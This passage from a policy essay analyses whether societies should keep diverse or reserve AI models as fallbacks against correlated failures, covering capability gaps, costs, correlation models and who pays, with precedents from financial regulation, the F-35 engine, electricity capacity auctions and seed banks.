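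Bunn (2004) replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that the outcome depends on how strong such effects are. In one of Sagan's examples, a single guard has a 75% chance of doing the job, and each additional guard lowers everyone's chance by 15 percentage points. The chance that at least one guard succeeds peaks at 84% with two guards and falls to zero with six. If each new guard instead lowers the others' chance by 5% of its current level, the team's chance of success soon approaches 100%. Bunn added that a larger force can require two people to be present for any critical task, which makes a single traitor less dangerous. He recommended using mock attacks to find out how guards really behave. A hospital could do the same by switching off its main AI system without telling staff in advance, as long as someone stood by to protect patients.

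### When another system lowers total risk

Let L be the damage from losing every system and H the damage from the irreversible harm. Adding a system reduces the expected damage if

P(all existing systems fail and the new one works) × L > P(the new system alone causes the harm) × H

Suppose that each system has a 2% chance of going out of service for good, as before, but only a 0.1% chance of causing the harm, and that all these failures are independent. A second system lowers the chance of losing every system by 1.96 percentage points and raises the chance of the harm by about 0.1 points, so it is worth adding unless the harm is at least about 20 times as bad as losing every system. A third system lowers the chance of losing every system by only another 0.04 points and again raises the chance of the harm by about 0.1 points, so it is worth adding only if losing every system is more than about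 2.5 times as bad as the harm.

Shared weaknesses reduce the benefit. If the two systems' losses of service correlate at ρ = 0.3, the second system prevents only 1.37 points, and it stops being worthwhile once the harm is about 14 times as bad. Since the number of suppliers is a poor guide to ρ, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that an audit should estimate how similarly the models behave and check that estimate against actual failures.

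The extra harm depends mostly on what the new system can do and who can use it. A model that only reads scans and reports to a doctor can miss a tumor, but it can hardly cause a disaster outside the hospital. Several such models could back each other up at little risk to the public, even if they gave up performance. Another general-purpose model that is as capable as the best and open to anyone would also be a useful fallback, but it would give people who want to do harm one more system to try.

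## What does diversity cost in capability, and when is it worth the price?

A fallback that is safe to keep may still not be worth keeping. Institutions that use it every day may get worse results than they would from the best model. Developing the fallback also takes data and computing power that could have improved the leading model. Someone has to test it and pay for machines that can take over the work if the leading model fails.

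### How far behind is the next model?

Open-weight models show the capability gap most clearly. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap in days by finding when a publicly available proprietary model first scored at least as high as each open-weight model on the Progress Index. The index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, covers models from different years. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368.

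| Open-weight model | Score | Lag when the weights came out | Lag on December 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, China) | 337 | 64 days | 93 days |
| Ergo (Amazon, US) | 323 | 175 days | 177 days |

A hospital that switched to Kimi in early December would get a model roughly as capable as the best public model at the start of September. Kimi fell another 29 days behind in the 29 days after its weights came out, and any reserve model that nobody updates would fall behind at the same rate.

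These lags are fairly typical. Raschka puts the lag at release at 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1. On its own index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for the best open-weight models in early 2026, with a score gap about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But public tests may overstate open models' capabilities. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones.

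A rival's proprietary model can be a closer substitute. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives scores on another Artificial Analysis scale from that model's launch in October. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, Kimi scored 55, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both scored 53. A company using Opus 5.5 could therefore choose among three other developers' models within five points of it.

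Test scores don't translate directly into money. If two models read scans equally well, a hospital loses nothing by using the one with the lower general score, but a team hunting for software flaws may lose a great deal by using a lower-scoring model. One rough way to convert a lag into money is to estimate how fast the best model becomes more useful. If its value to an institution rises by 12 a year, an institution using a model 93 days behind loses about 3 a year, and one using a model 177 days behind loses about 6. The earlier example of 100 institutions assumed a gap of 3.

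A lower price can make up for part of the gap in capability. According to Willison, Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Opus 5.5. Suppose an institution pays 4 a year to run the best model and would pay 2 to run the alternative, which does work worth 3 less. Switching saves 2 and loses 3, so the net loss is 1, or more if the weaker model needs more attempts or checking.

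### What a second system costs to build

Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates of training costs up to July 2026. The most expensive run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023, counting only energy and the depreciation of hardware during the run. In an older analysis, Epoch AI projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued. It also found that research staff made up 29–49% of the cost of developing a model, and energy only 2–6%. A government that lent its machines to a second developer would therefore still leave a large part of the development cost uncovered.

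A leading developer spends only a small part of its research computing budget on the final training run. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and other research. A follower that already knows what works could avoid much of this spending.

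It is unclear how much followers save this way. Epoch AI also examined two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, that published their accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. If followers need fewer experiments, final training runs should take up a larger share of their research computing than of OpenAI's. This was true of MiniMax but not of Z.ai.

A developer that adopts the leader's methods saves money by skipping experiments, but those experiments are its main chance to find a different approach, and it may also adopt the leader's blind spots. Exploring for itself could cost up to ten times as much as the final run.

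Two developers that split a fixed budget would also each have less computing power than one developer with all of it. If training costs halve every eight months, as estimated, each developer with half the budget would reach the single developer's level roughly eight months later, or sooner if budgets keep growing. In practice the total isn't fixed, since a second developer may attract investors who would not have funded the first.

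### Cheaper copies of the leader

Distillation is often the cheapest way to build a second system. The student model learns from the leading model's answers, so its developer needs fewer experiments and fewer people to write correct answers. But the student learns to match those answers whether or not they are right.

*Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) distinguishes how closely a student model matches its teacher from how accurate it is. If the teacher misses a pattern, the student can keep improving at imitation without improving at the task. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that students disproportionately picked up their teachers' errors, and that this imbalance grew as they relied more on the teacher. Developers usually combine distillation with other training, so the loss of independence varies by model.

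Suppose the leading model misreads 5 scans in 100. A model distilled from it also misreads 5, including 3 of the same scans. A weaker model that learned independently misreads 10, but it shares the leader's errors only by chance, so both are wrong on one scan in 200. If a hospital wants a second reader to catch the leader's errors, the independent model catches 90% of them and the distilled one only 40%. If a power cut stops the leader, the distilled model is the better replacement because it makes half as many errors.

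A distilled fallback can therefore be good value as protection against outages if it runs on separate machines, but it is a poor choice for protecting against a flaw in the leading model.

### Programs that failed together

Even systems built completely separately may not fail independently. Engineers learned this from *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer follows the majority. By 1986, Airbus had already used two separately written programs to control the wing flaps of its A310. That year, Knight and Leveson reported a test of the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

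Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million cases.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed in the same case 1,255 times, about ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

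Some students independently made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and cause different people to make the same error.

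Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They had 23 models each write the program in three languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the 200 tests. On a million new cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently. They traced many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the instructions.

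Redundancy still helped. A single program failed in 387 of the million cases on average. When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer of three programs, the average fell to 131. If the programs had failed independently, it would have fallen to less than one.

Writing N versions of a program used to cost about N times as much as writing one, but language models have greatly reduced this cost, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out. A hospital can now afford several versions of its scheduling software. But the AI models that write these versions still cost hundreds of millions of dollars each to develop.

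### Dividing the data

A society that wants several different models could also train each on different data. Each model would then learn from less data, which normally makes it worse. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) tests whether this disadvantage lasts when models learn from text that other models wrote.

This matters because AI now writes much of the text that future models may learn from. A model that trains repeatedly on its own output can suffer *model collapse*, in which it forgets rare information and repeats its own errors. Hodel and West's experiment worked as follows:

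1. They divided a set of Wikipedia articles equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model, and trained each copy on its part.
2. Each copy wrote new text.
3. They pooled and shuffled all the new text, divided it equally among the copies again, and trained them on it.
4. They repeated this until they had trained the models ten times, and tested them each time on real Wikipedia text.

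The total amount of training text stayed the same, so with 16 copies, each got a sixteenth. The test measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better.

The single model did best at first and still had the highest average after two or three rounds, but its performance then declined quickly. Using four models gave the best average over all ten rounds. Using sixteen gave poor results at first, but they improved. When the models were almost three times as large, using sixteen gave the best average over ten rounds.

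Hodel and West think this happens because a model learns little from text that resembles what it would have written anyway, while another model's text may contain something it lacks. Replacing a tenth of the artificial text with real text in each round reduced the single model's decline, but using more models still became better as the rounds went on.

The initial loss in capability can also be avoided. Two models from different families, both trained on the full dataset, did better from the start than two from the same family. The loss also disappeared when the second model was trained on new data instead of half of the existing data.

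The models in this experiment had at most about 355 million parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), while today's leading models probably have trillions. Real developers also select their data, and they are unlikely to train a model ten times over on almost entirely artificial text. The result is therefore better evidence that the short-term loss in capability can reverse than of when it would in practice.

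It also concerns quality rather than joint failure. Models that keep learning from the same pool of text could become more alike, and so less useful as fallbacks for each other, even while that pool keeps their average quality up.

### Can mixing models pay for itself?

If several models together gave better answers than the best one alone, institutions would use them for that reason and get fallbacks as a by-product. In an encouraging early study, *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024), up to six models proposed answers and another model combined them. Results improved with more models and with more varied ones.

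*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether combining models' answers helps because the models differ. It compared the combined answers of six models with six answers from the strongest of those models, combined in the same way. On a test of instruction following, a single answer from the strongest model won 53.1% of comparisons with reference answers, the six models' combined answers won 59.1%, and the strongest model's combined answers won 65.7%. Most of the benefit therefore came from having several answers to combine, and the weaker models lowered the quality of those answers.

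In a second experiment, they used one model best at general knowledge, one at mathematics and one at reasoning about computer code. For each subject, repeating the best model beat all 13 mixtures. When they combined the three subjects into one test, which should suit a mixture, two of the 13 mixtures scored higher, by only 0.17 and 0.35 percentage points.

More recent models gave a similar result. Marjanović, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems*, tested 23 models from six families on difficult science questions. They chose teams in eight ways, for example by accuracy or by how much the models' errors differed. They also tried three ways to get one answer from a team: sending each question to the model most likely to get it right, taking a majority vote, and having another model judge the answers.

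Larger teams were more likely to include at least one model with the right answer, but adding models nearly always made the team's final answers less accurate. On the largest test, the best model answered 29.4% of questions correctly, or 32.2% when it answered each question five times and took a majority vote. Nearly all the mixed teams did worse than this. Most of the few teams that beat their best member combined models from a single family, which is the least useful mixture for a hospital worried about losing a supplier.

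*When Agents Disagree* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the studies. Whether a mixture helps depends on how well the system can recognize the better answer. Suppose model A is right 80% of the time, model B is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 56% of questions, only A on 24%, and only B on 14%. A system that always picked the right answer when only one model had it would score 94%. A system that picked at random would score 75%, less than A alone. To beat A, the system must pick correctly in more than 63% of the cases where only one model is right.

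The benefit of diversity is even more limited on hard questions. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared the internal computations of different models and found them most similar on problems the models got wrong, which is where variety would help most.

These tests measure answers when every model is running, so they aren't evidence against having a fallback. They do suggest that a fallback will rarely improve daily work enough to justify having one for that reason alone. A hospital will usually do best by using its best model every day and switching to the fallback when it fails.

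### Testing and spare machines

A fallback that handles no daily work needs regular tests, which cost little in computing. Suppose a hospital tests its fallback on 1,000 real tasks a month, each with 20,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output. At Kimi K3.1 Pro's prices, the computing would cost $60 a month. Having a staff member who costs $60 an hour spend three minutes checking each answer would cost $3,000, or 50 times as much. The hospital could save most of this by checking only the answers where the fallback and the main model disagree, but it would then miss any error they share.

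Spare machines are likely to cost much more. Suppose running all the hospital's work on Kimi would cost $100,000 a year, and its busiest hour is three times as busy as average. A supplier that promises to handle that peak load at any time must set aside machines that could otherwise earn up to $300,000 a year. It can sell ordinary access more cheaply only because its customers are busy at different times.

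However, reserve machines don't have to sit idle. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI uses most of its research computing for experiments, and a developer could pause many such experiments for a day or two to serve a failed rival's customers. This would delay some research but wouldn't require a second set of machines. Someone would still have to prepare the software and practice the switch, since a data center set up for training can't necessarily start serving hospitals within minutes.

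### How many institutions should use the second model?

The example of 100 institutions can show when diversity is worth the lost capability. Model A is worth 100 a year to each of N institutions, and model B is worth g less. Each model fails with probability p in a given year, and their failures have correlation ρ. If n institutions fail at once, society loses c × n², where c measures how serious joint failures are (c = 1 in the earlier example). Let v = p(1 − p), and let x be the share of institutions that use B.

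The best share follows in four steps:

1. The chance that A fails while B keeps working is v(1 − ρ), and the chance that only B fails is the same.
2. If everyone uses A, a failure of A alone costs society cN². If a share x uses B, it costs only c(1 − x)²N², but a failure of B alone now costs cx²N². If both models fail, society loses cN² however the institutions are divided.
3. The split therefore saves 2x(1 − x)cN²v(1 − ρ) a year on average, and costs gNx in capability.
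4. The best split is the one at which moving one more institution would cost exactly as much as it saves.

This gives

best share on B = 1/2 − g / (4cNv(1 − ρ))

or zero if the result is negative. Even if B is just as good as A, no more than half of the institutions should use it.

With 100 institutions, a gap of 3 and a 2% chance of failure, v is 0.0196. The table gives the best share on B for three levels of damage and three correlations.

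| Loss if all 100 fail together | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of A's yearly value to all of them (c = 0.5) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One year's value (c = 1) | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Five years' value (c = 5) | 42% | 39% | 31% |

At c = 1, active diversity is worthwhile only if ρ is below about 0.23, and even at ρ = 0 the gain is tiny. Moving 12 institutions to B saves about 41 a year and costs 36, a net gain of 5 when total output is 10,000. Moving 50 would save 98 and cost 150, which is worse than leaving everyone on A. At c = 5, moving 42 institutions saves about 478 and costs 126, and a moderate correlation hardly changes the best share to move.

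The capability gap matters just as much. At c = 1 and ρ = 0, nobody should use B if the gap is more than about 3.9. If the best model's value rises by 12 a year, as assumed earlier, a lag of 93 days would keep the gap below this limit, but a lag of 177 days would not. If a lower price reduced the gap to 1.5, the best share for B would rise from 12% to 31%.

### What a reserve is worth

With a standby reserve, everyone uses A and nobody bears the capability gap in normal times. The reserve helps when A fails and B still works. If it then prevents a share r of the loss, it is worth up to

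r × c × N² × v × (1 − ρ)

a year, before its own costs. With c = 1 and both r and ρ at one half, this is 49 a year, or about 0.5% of output. At that correlation, no institution should use B every day, yet the reserve could still be worthwhile.

A reserve can prevent just over half of the loss by keeping only 30 of the 100 institutions running, because 70 then fail instead of 100 and the loss falls from 10,000 to 4,900. The first machines in the reserve therefore prevent the most loss.

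Even so, idle machines can cost more than the reserve is worth. In this example, a reserve for 30 institutions is worth about 50 a year, so it is worthwhile only if the machines cost less than about 1.7 a year per institution, or 1.7% of what each institution gets from model A. Research machines that developers can borrow in an emergency might meet that condition more easily than dedicated ones. Five institutions could also use B every day to keep it tested. Together they would lose at most 15 a year in capability, less than a third of what the reserve is worth.

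Both forms of diversity are worth more when joint failures are more serious. At c = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the best split puts about 35% of institutions on B and gains 118 a year after subtracting the loss from the capability gap. A reserve that prevents half the loss would be worth 245 a year before its own cost, so it is better than the split if it costs less than 127 a year.

This model is invented, and its numbers are only illustrations. An institution can estimate g by trying both models on its own work. The other inputs are much less certain:

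- **p:** Status pages record short outages, but there have been too few long or permanent losses to estimate how often they happen.
- **c:** No AI failure has yet stopped most of a country's hospitals or banks, so nobody knows how much damage one would do, or whether it would grow with the square of the number that fail.
- **ρ:** Researchers have measured it for test questions more than for serious failures. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) sets out a way to study it for AI-written programs, using twelve models and 224 problems, but that would not cover data centers or government orders.
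- **r:** It depends on whether the reserve has enough machines and whether staff can switch to it, which only a realistic rehearsal could show.

Society can choose diversity for some uses of AI and not for others. Knight and Leveson expected that few projects could afford to duplicate all their software, and that engineers would more likely protect only the functions whose failure could do the most damage. Suppose 100 hospitals use AI both to read emergency scans and to write appointment letters, and each task is worth 100 a year to each hospital. If c is 5 for the scans and 0.1 for the letters, and ρ is 0.3 for both, a reserve that prevents half the loss is worth about 343 a year for the scans and 7 for the letters.

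## Who should pay for diversity, and by what means?

In the example of 100 institutions, a reserve that could keep 30 of them running was worth about 50 a year. Suppose it costs 30 a year, split equally, and the losses it prevents would have fallen evenly on all 100. Each institution then pays 0.3 a year and gains 0.5. But an institution that refuses to pay saves 0.3, and the slightly smaller reserve raises its own expected losses by only about 0.004. All 100 can reason this way, so the reserve may never exist unless somebody makes them pay or pays for them.

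### Four possible payers

Suppose a hospital, a bank and a small design firm in the same town rely on model A, for which they pay $200,000, $790,000 and $10,000 a year. A shared reserve would cost $50,000 a year. On average, it would prevent yearly losses of $60,000 to the hospital and its patients, $38,000 to the bank and its customers, and $2,000 to the design firm. The table shows four ways to divide the cost.

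| Who gets the bill | Hospital | Bank | Design firm | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users, by how much they spend on A | $10,000 | $39,500 | $500 | $0 |
| Those who benefit, by how much | $30,000 | $19,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| A's developer, if it recovers 80% through higher prices | $8,000 | $31,600 | $400 | $10,000 (developer) |
| Taxpayers | $0 | $0 | $0 | $50,000 |

Charging users for adding to the common risk resembles making polluters pay. Its main advantage is that users can lower their charge by moving some work to another model. But a hospital that picks the best model for its patients has done nothing wrong, and its choice adds to the risk only because others made the same one. Spending is also a crude measure of risk. If the bank uses A mostly to answer routine questions, its $39,500 share greatly overstates the harm that losing A would do.

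If those who benefit pay in proportion to their benefit, nobody pays more than the protection is worth to them. A hospital with its own independent fallback would pay less, because it needs the reserve less. But it is hard to find out how much each one benefits. The hospital has a reason to understate what it would lose in an outage, and nobody can bill each patient who might need a scan during one.

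A's developer profits from serving everyone and knows more than its customers about what could make A fail. How much of a charge it bears itself depends on its rivals. The developer can't raise its price much if customers can easily move to a rival that pays no charge, but it can pass nearly all of the charge on to them if they have nowhere else to go.

It makes sense for taxpayers to pay for the part of the benefit that reaches everyone. But if the reserve is free, the hospital has less reason to keep its own fallback, and A becomes a safer product at other people's expense.

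Institutions often pass a charge on to others. A hospital recovers the money from insurers, patients or the government, and a bank recovers it from its customers. A design firm can raise its prices only if its competitors face the same charge. If they avoid the charge by using another model, the firm has to switch too or accept a lower profit. A charge can still be useful when the public ends up paying it, as long as it changes what institutions choose.

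The fairest division is probably for institutions to pay for protection against their own losses and for taxpayers to pay for protecting everyone else. An extra charge on users of the most common model makes sense only if some of them should switch to another model.

Governments have several ways to put such a division into practice.

| Instrument | What it buys | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|
| Charge on concentration | Active diversity | Users of the most common model |
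| Duty to keep a tested fallback | A reserve | Institutions under the duty |
| Buying from two suppliers | Active diversity | The buyer |
| Payments for standby capacity | A reserve | Customers through a levy, or taxpayers |
| Publicly funded model | A reserve, or active diversity if people use it daily | Taxpayers |

### A charge on the most common model

A charge on concentration works like Weitzman's tax on common crops. In the example of 100 institutions, model B was worth 3 a year less than model A, and the best split put about 12 institutions on B if the two models failed independently. A regulator could bring about that split as follows:

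1. When everyone uses A, the regulator charges each user 3.9 a year, roughly what society would save if one of them moved to B.
2. An institution that moves gives up 3 in capability but avoids the charge of 3.9, so some institutions move.
3. As they leave, each further move prevents less damage, and the regulator lowers the charge to match.
4. After about 12 have moved, the charge is down to 3 and nobody else gains by moving.

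The 88 remaining users of A then pay about 264 a year in total, far more than the roughly 5 that society gains from the split, but the regulator can return the money to all users in equal shares of 2.64. Users of A pay 3 and users of B give up 3 in capability, so after the refund each user loses 0.36 but avoids expected losses of about 0.41.

The charge is easy to get wrong. If ρ were 0.3, nobody in this example should use B, so a charge that led anyone to switch to it would waste capability. The regulator would have to decide which models count as different and adjust the charge whenever one improved, perhaps every few months. It should also exempt users like the design firm, whose failure would harm hardly anyone else.

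### A duty to keep a fallback

A government can require critical institutions to keep a fallback and test it. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, imposes a weaker version of this duty on financial firms. They must have exit strategies for outside computing services that support their critical or important functions. This includes identifying alternatives, planning the move, and testing and reviewing their plans.

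The duty should cover a hosted AI model if a bank relies on it for such a function. But unlike a standby system, an exit plan can depend on the old supplier continuing to serve the bank during the move, which a ban like the one on Fable 5 would have prevented. A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has no supplier to leave, but the model could still have a serious flaw.

DORA also lets EU supervisors oversee critical suppliers directly. In November 2025 the supervisors named the first 19, based partly on how easily customers could replace each one, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes those listed as cloud, data center, network and financial technology suppliers. AI developers are not a separate category, but Google and Microsoft are listed for their cloud services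 and also supply AI models.

Britain has similar rules for "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) lists nine so far. The Treasury named the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in July 2026, and BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 in November. None of them is mainly an AI developer. Regulators can demand information from these suppliers, assess how well they would recover from a disruption, and make and enforce rules for them, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. These powers cover only a supplier's critical services to finance, and financial firms remain responsible for the risks of using that supplier.

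The British rules may make each supplier more reliable, but they don't by themselves give customers an alternative. Some suppliers already provide diversity within their own service. For example, the payments company Form3 runs on several cloud providers at once.

British authorities are considering the risks from AI developers too. A January 2026 report on AI in finance by Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended using the powers over critical suppliers, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026). The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* describes work with industry on the risks of relying on a few outside model providers. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record the group's concern that suppliers can change a model at short notice while the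 firms using it know little about its design.

Firms' limited knowledge of outside AI systems would make any duty hard to enforce. In a survey of British financial firms, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems they considered most important, up from 35% in 2024. Yet only 24% of respondents had deep knowledge of outside systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Some 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts for outside systems.

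A rule that only required firms to use two AI developers would be too easy to satisfy. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 76% of surveyed financial firms use OpenAI's models, 57% use Google's and 35% use Anthropic's, so at least a third use models from two or more of these developers. But the three largest cloud providers serve more than 80% of the industry, so firms with different AI developers may still share a cloud provider.

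Fallback plans that look sound on their own can also fail when many firms rely on the same supplier. If 100 banks choose a fallback supplier that has room for only ten, 90 will be left without one if they all need it at once. EU financial firms already keep registers of their contracts for computing services, and supervisors used these registers to identify critical suppliers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). If the registers also listed each firm's intended fallback, supervisors could compare the promised capacity with the capacity available.

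DORA and the British rules cover the bank in the example, but not the hospital or the design firm. The hospital is a good candidate for a similar duty, but the design firm is not, because monthly tests of the kind described earlier would cost it about $37,000 a year to prevent an average loss of $2,000.

Britain is still deciding who should pay for overseeing critical suppliers. On November 24, 2026, its financial regulators asked how they should recover the cost, with answers due by January 19, 2027. They normally charge the firms they regulate, but they have also asked suppliers for data on their income from critical services, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). Fees based on that income would be a small example of making suppliers pay because they profit from scale, though the money would fund supervision and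 not any fallbacks.

### Two engines for one fighter

A large buyer can create an alternative by buying from two suppliers. The US government, which planned to buy about 2,450 F-35 fighters, tried this with the plane's engine.

Congress required the Pentagon to develop a second engine for the F-35 from the 1996 budget year. General Electric and Rolls-Royce designed one that could replace Pratt & Whitney's main engine without changing the airframe. The Pentagon tried to drop it from 2007, but Congress kept paying until 2011. The Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Alternate Engine Program* puts the spending through 2009 at about $2.5 billion, with another $1.9–2.9 billion needed to finish development.

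Supporters of the second engine argued that if every F-35 had the same engine, one flaw could ground them all. They also expected competition to lower prices and make both suppliers more responsive. Opponents replied that a second engine would roughly double the development cost and halve the savings from mass production. An official in the F-35 program office said the extra cost might mean 50 to 80 fewer aircraft over five years. Two engines would also need two sets of spare parts, and aircraft carriers had little room for them. Defense Secretary Robert Gates expected the Navy and the Marine Corps to choose one engine each, so only the Air Force would have used both.

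The financial case for a second engine depended on how much competition would save. *Joint Strike Fighter* (Sullivan, 2010) gave estimates from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. The main engine would cost $62.5 billion over the rest of the program, and competition would require another $4.5–5.7 billion, which the government would recover if competition saved 10.1–12.6%. The Air Force had projected savings at least that large from the first four years of a similar competition for F-16 engines. However, the Pentagon and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization, each concluded that the savings would not cover the cost. The Congressional Research Service saw no way to calculate the chance that an engine flaw would ground the whole fleet, so the financial comparison left out the main benefit of a fallback.

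Such a grounding came three years after the program ended. After an F-35's engine caught fire on June 23, 2014, the military grounded all 97 aircraft, according to AVweb's *F-35 Fleet Grounded*. Inside Defense reported that the grounding lasted nearly two weeks. But the second engine would probably not have prevented it. Sullivan assumed that competitive buying would start in the 2015 budget year, so nearly all the aircraft flying in July 2014 would still have had the main engine.

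The F-35 later had a more persistent engine problem. GAO's *F-35 Aircraft* found that the Pentagon wanted no more than 6% of the fleet out of action because of engine trouble, but met that goal in only one month between January 2021 and February 2022. The figure for its other fighters was generally 1% or less. A second engine model might have helped, but it would have needed its own repair shops. The F-35 program bought aircraft before it had enough repair capacity, according to Defence Industry Europe's *GAO report says F-35 readiness declined in fiscal 2025*.

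A national health service could buy AI in a similar way, by assigning some hospitals to one developer and some to another. It could change the shares each year to reward lower prices and better service, as the Pentagon did with engines for the F-15 and F-16 from 1985 to 1990. Over that period, one supplier won 51% of the orders and the other 49%. The health service would bear the loss from using a less capable system in some hospitals, but might recover some of it through lower prices. This method can fail if both developers rent the same data center, and a design firm too small to influence what suppliers offer could not use it.

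The Pentagon was by far the largest buyer of fighter engines, so it would have received much of the second engine's benefit, whereas the benefits of fallback diversity in AI are spread over thousands of institutions. Changing models is also much quicker than replacing an engine, so a government can start with a small contract and expand it if the second model proves useful, instead of paying for 15 years of development first.

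### Paying for machines that wait

Electricity grids also need equipment that rarely runs. A power plant that customers need only on the coldest evenings may not sell enough electricity to stay in business. Some grid operators therefore hold auctions in which plants promise to be available in a future year. The winners receive a payment for each megawatt they promise, even if they never have to run, and pay a penalty if they can't run when called. Customers cover the cost through their electricity bills.

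A government could hold a similar auction for AI. It would decide how much work must continue if a leading model fails, and developers would bid to supply the machines, a replacement model and staff to help customers switch. A developer that can pause its research in an emergency could bid less than one that has to leave machines idle.

The cost of such promises can change quickly. The capacity auction held by PJM, the largest US grid operator, for the year starting in June 2025 came to $14.7 billion, up from $2.2 billion the year before. Paying for capacity also doesn't guarantee that it will be available. When a severe storm hit the eastern United States in December 2022, many gas plants in PJM's area failed to run, even though their owners had promised they would be available. The cold had disabled equipment and reduced the supply of gas, so plants with different owners failed together.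 An auction that selected AI capacity on price alone could have the same problem if several of the winning suppliers used one data center.

AI is also harder to buy this way because models are not interchangeable. A megawatt is the same whichever plant produces it, but a hospital has to test each model on its own scans before relying on it. The auction would need separate contracts for different tasks, with fewer bidders for each. But AI answers can travel farther than electricity, so the reserve can be in a region the original failure did not reach, if the law allows patients' data to go there.

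### Seed banks and public AI

Public seed banks are a precedent for taxpayer-funded reserves. A farmer who grows an old crop variety preserves traits that breeders may need later, but earns nothing for preserving them. According to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Crop Genetic Resources*, private breeders can't capture much of the value of raw seed collections either, so they rely on the public sector to collect and study seeds and do early breeding work.

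In 1970, the genetic uniformity of US corn helped southern corn leaf blight cut the crop by 15%. By 1993, the National Research Council judged that US corn and wheat had become less vulnerable, partly because of efforts to breed in more diversity. Breeders also keep releasing new varieties, so farmers change what they plant over time even when many grow the same variety in a given year. Replacing AI models rapidly could protect users from old flaws in the same way, but it doesn't help when a supplier suddenly withdraws its service.

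Storing seed can be cheap. Norway built the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which holds duplicates from seed banks around the world, for about $9 million. In 2015, researchers withdrew seeds from it to rebuild a collection they could no longer use because of the war in Syria.

Keeping an AI model ready would cost far more than storing seeds, because the model needs machines and regular updates. Stored seeds also become outdated, since they stop adapting to new diseases. But a breeder can spend years developing one useful trait from an old variety, while a hospital that loses its AI system needs a complete replacement that works immediately.

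Some proposals for public AI would fund much of this. The Public AI Network (2024) calls for models and other infrastructure that are open to everyone, under public control and permanently funded. It argues that a public option would ensure that consumers always have a low-cost, high-quality provider. Permanent funding would suit a fallback, which is useless if its budget ends before an emergency. But the group is mainly concerned about the power of a few large companies and wants people to use public AI every day, so its proposal would mainly fund active diversity.

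A public model may still depend on private companies. A government could save money by adapting a company's open-weight model and renting machines from a large cloud provider. The result might serve the public well in normal times but fail at the same time as the systems it was supposed to back up. Governments that want a public model as a fallback should also require different training data, separate machines and enough capacity for extra users in an emergency.

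The cost of keeping a general-purpose public model in reserve may be hard to justify. Suppose a country of 50 million people spends $1 billion a year on one, or $20 per person. If the leading system has a 2% chance of a major failure each year and the reserve would prevent half of the damage, the failure would have to cost at least $100 billion for the reserve to pay for itself on those grounds alone. A model that only reads emergency scans would cost much less and might still prevent some of the worst harm.

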